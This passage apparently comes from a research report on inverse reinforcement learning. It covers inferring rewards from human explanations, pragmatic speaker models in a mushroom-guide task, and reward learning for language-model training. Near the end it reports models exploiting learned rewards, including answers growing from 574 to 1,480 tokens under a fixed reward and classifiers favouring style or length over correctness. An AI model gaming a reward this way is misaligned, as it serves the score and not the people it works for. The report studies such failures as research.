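An ordinary mistake about the listener can still reverse a conclusion. In the 15 explanations of the blocked gates, the fitted weight on plan changes was −0.69. Suppose the explainers knew that the listener preferred gate A, then B, C and D, but the researchers wrongly think that he parked by gate C and prefers C, then A, B and D. If orders with the same number of plan changes were equally popular, the researchers would count an average of 1.93 plan changes in the recorded orders, against 1.83 in random orders. The fitted weight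 would then be +0.21, and explainers who were avoiding plan changes would appear to seek them (derived here).

In the escape-room task, explainers answered a question about which route the person inside would take if every place were safe. Their answers reduced this risk, but showed only what they thought the listener's first plan was, not what they thought the later plans were.

### Doing, showing and explaining

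People also act differently when they know that somebody is learning from them. The cognitive scientist Mark Ho and colleagues showed this in a 2016 experiment, which *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) describes and reanalyses. Sixty people moved around grids with a goal worth 10 points. The grids had tiles of three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. The experimenters told others that another person would watch them and then play on a different grid, and that they would also receive that person's points.

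Participants who were teaching were more likely to visit several safe colours and loop over safe tiles repeatedly. These detours showed the learner which colours were safe. An observer who took the detours for ordinary behaviour might conclude that the participants enjoyed walking on coloured tiles.

Milli and Dragan call a person who simply pursues the goal "literal" and one who chooses informative actions "pedagogic". A robot can also interpret people in either way. They prove that a robot that mistakes a teacher for a literal person does at least as well as one that makes the opposite mistake. The proof has three steps:

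1. A teacher helps a literal robot at least as much as a literal person does, because the teacher chooses actions to suit that robot.
2. With a literal person, the literal robot does at least as well as the pedagogic one, because its assumption is correct.
3. Together, these mean that a teacher with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot.

The literal robot had an even greater advantage with real people. It inferred the reward slightly more accurately even from participants who were trying to teach, although that difference was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, but letting the robot estimate this for each person did not help. They also found that a model that predicts people's actions better can lead to worse inferences about their reward, so the 23 correct predictions in the scavenger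 hunt may not mean that the inferred reward was accurate.

The participants in *Order Matters* were trying to help a trapped person. In Milli and Dragan's terms, they were doing the task rather than teaching it, so the literal interpretation in maximum-entropy IRL suits their explanations. People asked to show a robot how to explain well might instead exaggerate the pattern they wanted it to notice.

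Even a perfect fit would recover only the reward that guided the explainers. The listener's actual effort affects the explainers' choices only through their beliefs about it, so the learned reward would include any mistaken belief they share.

### Preferences or mistakes?

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann argued in 2018 that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish what people want from how poorly they pursue it. According to Skalse's thesis, their result shows that degenerate solutions always exist when a program learns a reward and a model of the person's decision-making from the same behaviour and chooses the simplest combination of the two.

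Several rewards fit the explanations in the gate example. Suppose the probability of an order is proportional to exp(βθ × plan changes), where θ is the weight on plan changes and β describes how well the explainer pursues the reward. The data determine only the product βθ, which is −0.69. Explainers may dislike plan changes (θ = −0.69) and usually avoid them (β = 1). They may instead like plan changes (θ = 0.69) but usually choose badly (β = −1). Or they may have no preference and follow a habit that happens to produce these orders. The second account is absurd but hardly more complicated than the first, so a preference for simplicity does not reliably exclude it.

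One approach is to learn a model of people's decision-making and the reward in separate steps. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, but Skalse reports that they met significant practical difficulties. Another approach is to use what psychologists already know about human error. Chan, Critch and Dragan found in experiments that a wrong model of the person can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that a more accurate model reduces them.

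Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, review research that could supply such models. In one data set, people chose between more than 10,000 pairs of gambles. The payoffs and probabilities were known, which makes it easier to see how people's choices depart from a rational rule. A neural network trained on all of these choices predicted them better than any existing psychological theory, but a mixture of classic theories did equally well with far less data. Ho and Griffiths also describe "resource rationality", the idea that people make the best decisions they can with limited time and mental capacity. This assumption would rule out the explainer who consistently picks bad orders, because choosing at random would take less thought and give better results.

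Each of these replies adds an assumption or a second source of data, so none of them refutes Armstrong and Mindermann. For explanations, I find adding a second source more convincing, because researchers can measure listeners' effort directly.

Skalse and colleagues prove that even knowing the exact total reward of every trajectory leaves the reward function open to shaping, so a single workload score for a whole explanation cannot show which step was hard. Asking listeners which of two single steps took more effort would avoid this. With enough of these noisy comparisons, researchers could work out how much more effort one step takes than another, as long as listeners' errors follow the exponential pattern that the model assumes. The comparisons would not reveal a constant added to the effort of every step, but such a constant would not change the ranking of orders with the same number of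 facts.

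## Explanations as evidence about the reward of another task

In the walking example, the neighbour took the woman at her word and learned more about *c*, the weight on traffic, from one remark than from a year of watching her. He could also have considered why she chose that remark over others. People usually choose their words for their effect on the listener, so a learner that models this choice can infer more than the words literally mean.

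### Inverting a model of the speaker

Alice says that she ate some of the cookies. This would be literally true even if she had eaten all of them, but Bob concludes that some are left, because otherwise she would have said "all". The Rational Speech Acts framework, a model of language from cognitive science, describes Bob's reasoning in three steps.

1. A literal listener rules out only what contradicts the dictionary meaning of the words.
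2. A speaker who knows the truth, *w*, chooses an utterance *u* with probability proportional to exp(β × U(u, w)). U measures how good an effect the utterance would have on the literal listener, and β is how reliably the speaker picks the best one.
3. A pragmatic listener, such as Bob, works backwards with Bayes' rule: P(w|u) is proportional to P(u|w) × P(w).

The second step has the same exponential form as the models of noisy choice used in IRL, with an utterance in place of an action. In the usual version, U increases with how strongly the literal listener would believe the truth. *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) instead defines U as the reward that the listener would then earn. The unknown *w* is then a list of reward weights, and the third step infers them from what the speaker said.

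### Instructions or descriptions?

Their example is a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms. A mushroom is green, red or blue, and also spotted, solid or striped, which makes nine kinds. Green is worth 2 points and blue −2, spots are worth 1 and stripes −1, and red and solid are worth 0. Each patch has three different kinds, and the tourist picks one mushroom from each patch. The guide can see the first patch but not later ones, and can say only one thing.

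An instruction names a kind of mushroom. A literal tourist takes that kind if it is available and otherwise picks at random. A description gives the value of one feature, such as "green is +2". The tourist then usually picks the mushroom with the highest expected reward, assuming every other feature is worth zero.

The guide's choice depends on the horizon H, the number of patches the tourist will visit:

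U = [reward in this patch + (H − 1) × average reward over all possible patches] / H

Suppose the first patch has a spotted red mushroom worth 1, a striped red one worth −1 and a solid blue one worth −2. The scores below, calculated for this report from Sumers and colleagues' formulas, compare four true or sensible things to say.

| Utterance | This patch | Average patch | U, H = 1 | U, H = 2 | U, H = 3 | U, H = 4 |
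|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the spotted red one" | 1.00 | 0.25 | **1.00** | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| "Spotted is +1" | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | **0.67** | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| "Blue is −2" | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.48 | **0.64** | 0.72 |
| "Green is +2" | −0.67 | 1.28 | −0.67 | 0.31 | 0.63 | **0.79** |

The instruction is best for a tourist who visits only this patch, but if the tourist will visit four, the guide should talk about green mushrooms, even though none are in sight. As the horizon grew, Sumers and colleagues' simulated guide moved through the same stages.

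They also averaged the results over all 84 possible first patches. With a horizon of 1, a guide limited to instructions earned the tourist 1.75 points, the maximum possible. Descriptions did nearly as well, but only because the patches were so small that one feature often singled out the best mushroom. Instructions have a larger advantage in the first patch when it holds more kinds of mushroom. In a simulation-only paper, *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (2022), the same researchers found that a guide who could use both kinds of utterance used only descriptions once the horizon exceeded 2.

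### Learning from what the guide leaves out

A pragmatic listener can learn about features that the guide never mentions. Suppose an onlooker knows the value of every feature except green, which is equally likely to be worth 2 or 0. The onlooker hears the guide tell a newcomer at the patch above that "spotted is +1". Assume for simplicity that the guide's only alternative is to state the true value of green, that the newcomer will visit four patches, and that β is 3.

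| True value of green | U of describing spots | U of describing green | Probability of describing spots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.12 | −0.67 | 0.91 |

If green were valuable, the guide would probably have said so. Bayes' rule gives

P(green is worth 2) = (0.5 × 0.37) / (0.5 × 0.37 + 0.5 × 0.91) = 0.29

The onlooker's belief therefore falls from 50 to 29 per cent, although nobody has said a word about green.

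This inference fails if the newcomer is visiting only this patch. The guide then has no reason to mention green, whatever it is worth, and describes spots with a probability of 0.99. The onlooker should therefore stay at 50 per cent. An onlooker who wrongly assumes a horizon of 4 will still go down to 29 per cent, because they treat the guide's silence about green as evidence.

Sumers and colleagues reduce this risk by treating the horizon as another unknown. Their "latent-horizon" listener averages the probability of the utterance over the possible horizons, weighting each by its prior probability. The kind of utterance is evidence about the horizon, because an instruction suggests that the guide is thinking about the current patch and a description suggests that the guide is thinking further ahead.

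### An experiment with human guides

To test the model, Sumers and colleagues recruited 119 people online to act as guides and kept the data of the 99 who passed comprehension and attention checks. Each of them advised 28 tourists, which produced 2,772 utterances. The guides saw one patch and knew whether the tourist would visit zero, one or three more. They chose what to say from menus of 9 instructions and 16 descriptions, and never found out how the tourists did.

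The guides mostly gave instructions to tourists with one patch to visit and descriptions to the others, as the model predicts. Nearly all of them used both. The number is 96 in the paper's main text but 93 in its appendix, which also lists three guides who gave only instructions and three who gave only descriptions.

The researchers then passed each utterance to several listener programs. They measured the average reward each program would earn over all possible patches, where random picking earns 0 and perfect picking earns 1.75. In a second test, each program started from what it had inferred and learned by trial and error. Its regret is the reward it lost over 25 picks compared with always choosing the best mushroom.

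| Listener | Average reward | Regret after 25 picks |
|---|---|---|
| No utterance | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 1 | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes H = 4 | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, told the true horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, latent horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

A single utterance cut regret by 16 per cent when the listener took it literally and by up to 22 per cent when the listener reasoned about the guide. The task was easy to learn by trial and error, and the reductions would presumably be larger where mistakes do more harm, as they do with real mushrooms.

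Compared with literal interpretation, pragmatic reasoning raised the average reward by 0.42 for the 1,203 instructions and lowered it by 0.07 for the 1,569 descriptions. The gain for instructions makes sense because a literal listener learns nothing from "take the spotted red one" that helps in a patch without spotted red mushrooms. A pragmatic listener infers that the guide preferred this mushroom to the other two in view, and can draw conclusions about the value of spots and colours.

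Literal obedience also hinders later learning. In 57 per cent of the instructions, the guide named a kind other than the most valuable one, usually because the named kind was the best in the patch. A literal learner keeps picking that kind even after its own experience suggests that something better is available.

### When people don't speak as the model expects

The loss on descriptions comes from the speaker model's mistaken assumption that guides care only about the tourist's reward. Such a guide should sometimes exaggerate. At the patch in the example, for a tourist with two patches to visit, the false statement "spotted is +2" scores 0.81 while the true statement scores 0.67, because the false one makes the tourist more likely to take the right mushroom. A pragmatic listener allows for exaggeration and so gives the stated value too little weight when guides are honest, as they almost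 always were. The attention checks may have encouraged this honesty, since passing them required choosing true values.

The horizon the listener assumes for the guide also matters. In the simulation paper by Sumers and colleagues, the guide considered only the current patch, but the listener assumed a longer horizon. The listener generalised too far and did worse than a literal listener. Milli and Dragan had found the same danger in learning from demonstrations, where assuming a person is teaching can be worse than assuming they are not.

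In the experiment with people, the listeners that assumed a fixed horizon still beat the literal listener. However, these results are averaged over tourists who had one, two or four patches to visit. About two thirds of the tourists had more than one patch, so assuming a long horizon was often roughly right. The result is reassuring about moderate errors in the assumed horizon but doesn't contradict the simulation.

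A third assumption is the value of β, the guide's reliability. Sumers and colleagues set it to 3 because it gave the best results on the same utterances they used for the comparison, which slightly inflates the pragmatic listeners' scores. The effect is modest, since the latent-horizon listener scores between 0.85 and 0.94 with any whole number from 1 to 10, always above the literal listener's 0.79.

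This evidence suggests that a learner should consider why a person gave an instruction but take a description at face value. This may not hold outside the experiment, where people can exaggerate, speak vaguely or leave things out by accident. The menus also fixed what every utterance meant. A current language model can turn "I can't stand those lorries" into a statement about the weight on traffic, which removes much of the need for menus. But determining whether "can't stand" means a *c* of 2 or 20 still requires an assumption about the speaker.

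### Adding reasons to the likelihood

Sumers and colleagues infer the reward from words alone. Often a learner also has demonstrations, and can combine them with the words in one calculation. Maximum-likelihood IRL, which Vroman (2014) developed in a doctoral thesis, does this with an exponential model of each action.

*Learning from Explanations and Demonstrations* (Tulli, Wallkötter and colleagues, 2020) combined demonstrations with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have happened, or what someone would have done, if things had been different. *Learning from explanations with maximum likelihood inverse reinforcement learning* (Tulli, Melo and colleagues, 2022) added explanations to Vroman's framework. Tulli describes the aim as learning that resembles "why should I do that", rather than just learning a mapping from states to actions.

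The walk home shows why counterfactual explanations are so informative (the following example is worked out here). The neighbour has watched the woman choose the park ten times, with the gate locked on one evening in five. The probability of each choice is

1 / (1 + exp(4.52 − 7.2*c*))

This always rises with *c*, so, as before, no finite value fits best.

Now suppose she explains that she would still choose the park if the gate were locked on half of all evenings, but not if it were locked on six evenings in ten. Each statement describes an action in an environment that the neighbour has never observed. He can add it to the likelihood as if he had seen it:

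- Park, with the gate locked half the time: 1 / (1 + exp(5.6 − 4.5*c*))
- High street, with the gate locked six times in ten: 1 / (1 + exp(3.6*c* − 5.96))

The second probability falls as *c* rises, which stops the estimate from growing without limit. The product of the two probabilities and those of the ten walks is greatest when *c* is about 1.49. If he takes her statements as exact, *c* must lie between 1.24 and 1.66.

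Her explanation provides the second environment that Cao and colleagues' result requires, without anybody changing the lock. But it is a prediction of her own behaviour, which may be wrong. The calculation above assumes her statements are as reliable as real walks. A more cautious neighbour could use a smaller β for the statements, which would make the estimate depend more on the walks.

A reason can also supply a reward feature that the observer has left out, such as the friend who walks a dog in the park. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) work on this problem for robots in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*. Their method, ALGAE, alternates between two stages, one of which uses contrastive explanations to add features that the reward can use. Contrastive explanations give the reason someone did one thing rather than another. They help find missing features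 because they point to whatever distinguishes the two options, including things the designer never thought to measure.

Explanations can also accompany comparisons instead of demonstrations. *Tell Me Why* (Karalus, 2024) lets people say which of two trajectories they prefer and attach explanations to individual steps, so the learner can also identify which step made the difference.

The escape-room explainers' reasons could also help settle whether they sought or avoided changes in the listener's plan. "I mentioned that one first because he was heading straight for it" would be evidence that they sought changes, while "I didn't want him to keep changing his mind" would suggest that they avoided them. Zakershahrak and colleagues could have asked for such reasons with one extra question.

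### The program explains its reward and a person corrects it

The learner can also give explanations to the person. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that learns from recordings in which the driver always stops for people walking dogs. The recordings never show a dog alone. A reward for stopping for people with dogs and a reward for stopping for people or dogs both fit the recordings perfectly, but a car with the first reward might run over a stray dog.

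Their method uses feature attributions, which show how much each feature contributes to the reward in a given state. It works as follows.

1. The program estimates how probable each reward is, given pairs of trajectories in which one is marked as better.
2. It takes the most probable reward and shows a tester the reward's value in some recorded state, with the contribution of each feature.
3. The tester accepts or rejects this explanation. After a rejection, the program shows the explanation from another plausible reward, and the tester picks the better of the two. A tester who knows the right contributions can supply them directly.
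4. The program discards rewards that conflict with the answers, and repeats the test until an explanation passes in every chosen state.

If the first car encountered a person walking a dog, its explanation would give "dog" little weight of its own. The tester can spot the mistake without staging an encounter with a stray dog, or even thinking of one.

In theory, each choice between two random explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices would eliminate about 99 per cent of them. Real explanations are not random, and the remaining 1 per cent can still contain bad rewards. In the experiments, accuracy stopped improving after 64 choices when the reward was a weighted sum and after 256 when it was a neural network.

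Mahmud and colleagues tested the method on five small simulated tasks. In each one, the training data left out some situations or contained misleading correlations. The table gives the average reward in new situations when the tester chose between pairs of explanations. The gradient measures how much the reward would change if a feature increased slightly, and a saliency map shows the size of that change without its sign.

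| Task | IRL alone | With gradients | With saliency maps | True reward known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding water | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stopping for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoiding lava | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing a safe route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collecting coins | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

With gradients, the program came very close to the best possible result on four tasks and closed about 70 per cent of the gap on the fifth. More trajectories could not have achieved this, because they contained nothing about the new situations. When Mahmud and colleagues increased the number of trajectories from 2 to 2,048, IRL alone stopped improving after 128 for the weighted sums and 1,024 for the networks.

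The saliency maps show that a poor explanation can do harm. The tester may learn from a map that dogs matter, but not whether the car is trying to avoid or hit them. The tester's approval is then consistent with both, and on the dog task the corrected reward did far worse than the uncorrected one.

The paper reports no human testers, so it is unclear how well people would judge these explanations. Tables of contributions may be hard to read. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert, 2024) instead shows part of a trajectory next to an alternative, with the reward that each would receive. Its test also used a model in place of a person.

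Mahmud and colleagues also assume that the tester never makes a mistake. When the reward is a weighted sum, their method assigns zero probability to any reward that conflicts with even one answer, so a single mistake could permanently rule out the reward the tester had in mind. Their neural-network version penalises conflicts instead of forbidding them, and the weighted-sum version would probably need to do the same to work with real testers.

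## Learning rewards from human dialogue and written reasoning

The escape-room explainers chose from a short list of facts, but most people explain things in their own words. IRL can also treat speech and writing as behaviour, with each word or reply as an action.

Researchers first tried learning rewards from dialogue in spoken dialogue systems, which people use by talking to them. Collecting enough conversations to train and test these systems is expensive, but simulated users can supply artificial ones. Earlier simulators mainly reproduced the statistics of recorded conversations. *User simulation in dialogue systems using inverse reinforcement learning* (Chandramohan, Geist and colleagues, 2011) treated the simulator as an imitator of real users and used IRL to build it. Designers also usually wrote the dialogue system's own reward by hand, and *Inverse reinforcement learning for interactive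 systems* (Pietquin, 2013) discussed learning rewards from expert humans instead.

*Dialogue Generation* (2018) later applied adversarial IRL to the replies themselves. It assumes that a true reward guides how people reply in each context. The method treats the conversation so far as the state and compares human dialogues with those its current policy produces.

### Text as a decision problem

*Toward Diverse Text Generation with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2018) treats each next word as an action. The state is the text so far, and the transition is deterministic because the new state is always the old text plus the chosen word. Each human-written text is a demonstration. Current language models work the same way, except that their actions are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

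The standard way to train a language model on human-written answers is supervised fine-tuning, which raises the probability of each recorded word given the words before it. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this is behavioural cloning. The model can drift because it learns to continue human text but in use has to continue its own. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), the theoretical upper bound on the resulting loss grows with the square of the answer's length. For example, if a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong at each word and never recovers, on average about 5 words of a 100-word answer will fall at or after the mistake, compared with about 19 words of a 200-word answer.

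Behavioral cloning and IRL are closer for text than they were for driving. Transitions in text are deterministic, so maximum-entropy IRL makes a text's probability proportional to exp(total reward). A fine-tuned model already gives each text a probability *p*, and a total reward of ln *p* reproduces these probabilities exactly (derived here). A reward that can take any value for any text therefore adds nothing to the cloned model. IRL can still help if the reward is simpler than the writing it explains, or if training also uses texts the model wrote itself.

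### A sum over every possible text

Fitting a maximum-entropy reward to text requires the partition function Z, a sum over every possible text. Shi and colleagues used image captions that averaged 12.8 words and drew on a vocabulary of 4,939 words. That vocabulary allows about 10⁴⁸ possible 13-word captions.

The backward and forward passes don't help here, because they save computation only when different routes lead to the same state. The state is the whole text so far, so two different texts always lead to different states.

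This also makes reward ambiguity worse, because shaping can move reward freely between the words of a text. Even unlimited human writing would therefore show only how texts compare in total reward, not which words the reward came from (derived here).

Sampling can replace the sum. Shi and colleagues sampled a batch of captions from their current text generator and weighted them as in guided cost learning. This works poorly if the generator rarely writes high-reward captions, because a few captions then carry nearly all the weight. Starting with a generator already trained on real captions helped.

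The models were trained on 80,000 captions and tested on how well their generated captions covered the phrases in 5,000 unseen ones. On one version of this measure, IRL scored 0.609, cloning 0.508 and real captions 0.601. These scores measure the captions, so they don't show whether the reward captures what caption writers care about.

Another substitute is a classifier that estimates the probability D that a person wrote a given text. Training it requires only examples of human and machine text. If it becomes perfect, then

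ln(D / (1 − D)) = ln(probability that a person writes the text) − ln(probability that the model writes it)

The model then trains with D, or some function of it, as its reward. This reward depends on the current model as well as on people. Suppose 70 per cent of people begin a letter with "Dear" and the rest with "Hello", while the model begins 90 per cent of its letters with "Dear". The formula gives "Dear" a reward of ln(0.7/0.9) = −0.25 and "Hello" a reward of ln(0.3/0.1) = 1.10. These rewards push the model toward the human frequencies, but they would wrongly suggest that people dislike "Dear" if read as a description of human preferences. Maximum-entropy IRL would give "Dear" a reward ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 higher than "Hello". Fu and colleagues' adversarial method corrects for this by including the model's own probability in the classifier, but the language-model classifiers described below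 omit this correction.

### A soft value function in place of the sum

Wulfmeier and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, adapted a method called IQLearn, which needs neither samples nor a classifier. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, then turns the scores into probabilities by taking exponentials and dividing by their total. The logarithm of that total serves as the soft value V of the current text. Adding 1 to every score raises V by 1 but leaves the probabilities unchanged, so ordinary fine-tuning has no use for V. IQLearn uses it in a penalty. For each recorded word *a*, which turns text *s* into text *s′*, it minimises

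−ln π(a|s) + λ [ln π(a|s) + V(s) − γV(s′)]²

The first term is ordinary fine-tuning, which is all that remains when λ is 0. The expression in square brackets is the reward implied by the model's choices, in the same form that Cao and colleagues derived for noisy behaviour. Each V appears in the penalty for two neighbouring words, so the training of one word affects the next. The only sums are over the vocabulary.

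Wulfmeier and colleagues tested IQLearn on models with up to 3 billion parameters, using tasks that included summarising news and solving school arithmetic problems. IQLearn improved task scores slightly and increased the variety of the texts more clearly. On a small model, one IQLearn update took 196 milliseconds, compared with 189 for fine-tuning. Generating samples would have added 443 milliseconds.

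Adding the model's own texts to the training data increased variety considerably but barely improved accuracy. Wulfmeier and colleagues suggest this is because a language model cannot take back a word, whereas a driver who takes a wrong turn can get back to the route. Training on its own mistakes therefore can't teach the model to undo them unless it has some way to delete words.

They also examined the reward from the version of IQLearn that trained partly on the model's own texts. They ranked generated texts by total reward and compared that ranking with one from a standard quality measure for each task. The rank correlation was 0.64 for summaries of online posts, 0.43 for translations and 0.17 for arithmetic. For the rewards implied by plain fine-tuning, it was close to zero on every task. This is good evidence that IQLearn's reward contains information about quality. The low figure for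 arithmetic may reflect the scoring, which counts only the final number. They tested each reward only on its own task, so these results do not show whether a reward learned on one task would work on another.

### Demonstrations or comparisons?

Developers more often learn a language model's reward from comparisons, in which people see two answers and pick the better one. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual objective, which assumes that

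P(A preferred to B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B))

This is the maximum-entropy formula for a world with only two possible texts, so its sum has two terms and is easy to compute.

Comparisons can also cover mistakes that no expert would make, because people can judge the model's own answers. But collecting these judgements is often slow and expensive, according to *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025). Expert answers, by contrast, already exist in large numbers on sites such as Stack Exchange.

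Researchers can also turn a demonstration into a comparison by pairing it with a model's answer and assuming the expert's is better. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on such pairs without fitting a separate reward model. The assumption becomes less reliable as the model improves.

### Expert answers without the reasoning

Many expert answers leave out the reasoning behind them. A language model that reasons before answering could reach the same answer through countless lines of reasoning, and its probability of giving that answer is the sum over all of them. Even plain fine-tuning on these answers requires this sum, which is infeasible to compute.

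Cai and colleagues reward only the answer and let the model find its own reasoning through reinforcement learning. Their method, RARO, uses one language model in two roles. As the policy, it reasons and answers. As the critic, it compares the policy's answer with the expert's and either judges which is the expert's or declares a tie. The critic gets a reward for identifying the expert's answer, the policy gets one when the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's, and both get partial credit for a tie. Without the tie option, accuracy on one set of maths problems fell from 41.3 to 38.6 per cent.

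The table gives results for three tasks. In Countdown, the task is to combine four numbers to make 24, and DeepMath is a collection of harder problems. The poetry score is how often GPT-5, another language model, judged the program's poem better than the expert's. The last column is for ordinary reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers.

| Task | Before training | Fine-tuning | DPO | RARO | With answer checker |
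|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 2.0% | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion parameters | 44.2% | 42.3% | 36.9% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry wins, 7 billion parameters | 1.2% | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | – |

RARO recovers most of the benefit of an answer checker on Countdown and a little over half of it on DeepMath. The poetry result matters more for explanations because poems, like explanations, have no answer checker, but it depends on GPT-5's judgment of the poems.

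Cai and colleagues also used the critic after training, to choose among 16 answers to the same question in a knockout tournament. With the smallest model, this raised DeepMath accuracy from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent, so the critic can tell better answers from worse ones even when an expert wrote neither. They did not work out what it bases its choices on, and they list a more interpretable reward as future work. They trained separately for each task, so the results do not show whether a critic of maths answers could judge anything else.

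### Scoring the steps of a solution

When the expert's reasoning is available, a program can try to learn a reward for each step. *rePIRL* (2026) argues that learning the reward as well as the policy is useful in practice because a developer can combine the reward with others, such as a penalty for long-winded reasoning.

Fanconi and colleagues studied three sets of worked solutions. People wrote those for GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Language models wrote those for the medical questions in MedReason, which doctors checked, and for the mainly scientific questions in MMLU-Pro.

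A classifier trained to separate expert solutions from machine ones could succeed by learning the experts' style. Fanconi and colleagues therefore also put machine solutions in the "good" group if their final answer matched the expert's. The "bad" group contained the other machine solutions and expert solutions with errors inserted by the researchers. They describe this as learning from demonstrations alone. But when a question has one right answer, comparing a solution's answer with the expert's is much the same as grading it, and fine-tuning did not use this information.

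They compared three versions of the reward, which scored the last token only, every fifteenth token or every token. The best version for each model and dataset beat fine-tuning in seven of nine cases. The gains on GSM8K were 14 to 16 percentage points for all three models. The other four gains were 1.7 to 2.5 points, with margins of error of about 2 points on each score, so they could be due to chance. Scoring every token sometimes failed badly. One model solved only 38.4 per cent of the GSM8K problems with this reward, against 70.1 per cent with fine-tuning.

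This study examined the recovered reward more thoroughly than the others described here. Choosing the solution with the highest reward out of 16 beat choosing one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The researchers then used rewards learned with two other models to choose between a third model's solutions. This helped in all 18 combinations, 12 of which involved a different dataset from the one used to learn the reward. A reward for arithmetic steps is therefore somewhat useful for medical questions, although choosing between finished solutions is easier than training a new model.

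They also tested whether the reward could locate a mistake. They took correct GSM8K solutions, changed one number or operator in each, and looked for the sharpest drop in the score. For the best model, the drop came within one token of the error in 65.8 per cent of cases, against about 12 per cent expected by chance.

This is consistent with the earlier result that human texts alone cannot reveal which words earned the reward, because the classifier was also trained on wrong answers and deliberately damaged solutions. That training included inserted errors, so the test may have been easier than finding natural ones. The classifier's output is closer to a value than to a reward for a single step, because it estimates from everything written so far whether the solution belongs in the good group. A step's contribution is the change in this estimate. A researcher could apply the same idea to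 explanations by moving a single fact in each good one and having listeners confirm that the result is harder to follow.

### What a classifier picks up from human writing

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri et al., 2026) separated two things that a demonstration can teach, which are how people do a task and what makes the result correct. The data included 22,000 corrections that people had made to faulty computer programs. One model was trained only to produce corrections that a classifier would label as human. It learned to make small edits, as people do, but its corrections were no more likely to work. Another model, trained only to pass the programs' tests, became more accurate but tended to rewrite everything from scratch.

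Damani and colleagues then multiplied the two rewards, so that a correction earned nothing unless it passed the tests, and earned more if it looked human. Accuracy rose from 50 to 65 per cent while the edits stayed small. They conclude that style is easier to imitate than correctness because the demonstrations show style directly. The text of an explanation also doesn't show whether a listener understood it, so a classifier trained on explanations could easily reward ones that merely sound clear.

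A second experiment used 25,000 stories that people had posted on Reddit. A classifier that read the full text relied heavily on length, and the model's stories then swung between long and short as the model adapted to the classifier. Training became steadier when the classifier was given only a summary of each story's plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues learned about the reward mainly from such side effects, and they trained a new classifier for each task.

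In *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) train a language model without learning a reward. They run each text through a frozen copy of the model, use the copy's internal activations as reward features, and train the model until the average features of its own texts match those of the recorded texts. Abbeel and Ng's projection algorithm works in much the same way.

After training on Python programming problems with feature matching, the model solved 54.8 per cent of similar problems, compared with 48.3 per cent after fine-tuning. On eight other programming languages, fine-tuning lowered the score from 50.6 to 46.5 per cent, while feature matching raised it to 52.4. Feature matching therefore improved the model on new tasks as well, but Jelassi and colleagues did not recover a reward that could be examined.

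### A reward with named features

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) lists transparency through natural language as one attraction of language models. But most of the rewards described above are large networks, no easier to interpret than the models they train. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, built a reward from only eight features, including an answer's length, its topics, and scores for helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model. The reward also includes the features' squares and pairwise products, for a total of 44 weights.

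Despite the title, the demonstrations came from a language model, GPT-5.1, which wrote 4,000 answers, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own reward, which avoids pooling people with different preferences, at least when the groups are known in advance.

The weights revealed that a model could increase its reward simply by writing more, since length had a weight of 2.57 for adults and 3.75 for children. When Wiliński and colleagues kept the reward fixed during training, the average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The classifier eventually rated the model's answers as more expert-like than the experts' own. When they kept refitting the reward to the model's latest answers, the average length stayed near 648 tokens.

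Another language model then compared the answers with those of the original model. After fine-tuning alone, the model won 79.0 per cent of the comparisons that were not ties. Further training with the refitted reward raised this to 85.8 per cent, while the fixed reward lowered it to 58.1 per cent. DPO after fine-tuning reached 82.0 per cent. Simply maximising the helpfulness and harmlessness scores gave 73.8 per cent, which suggests that the demonstrations contributed more than the choice of features.

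Refitting makes the weights harder to interpret. As with "Dear" and "Hello", the weights describe how the experts differ from the current model, and they carry less information as the model becomes more like the experts. The length weights mainly reflect the model's answers at the time of fitting. A reader who took them for the experts' preferences would wrongly conclude that experts want answers to be as long as possible.

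Wiliński and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, once with a different language model and once with different prompts and demonstrations. Training with the reward after fine-tuning again beat fine-tuning alone, by 61.8 to 50.1 per cent and by 66.6 to 56.1 per cent. The procedure therefore carried over, but they fitted a new reward each time, so whether one set of weights would work in both settings remains untested.
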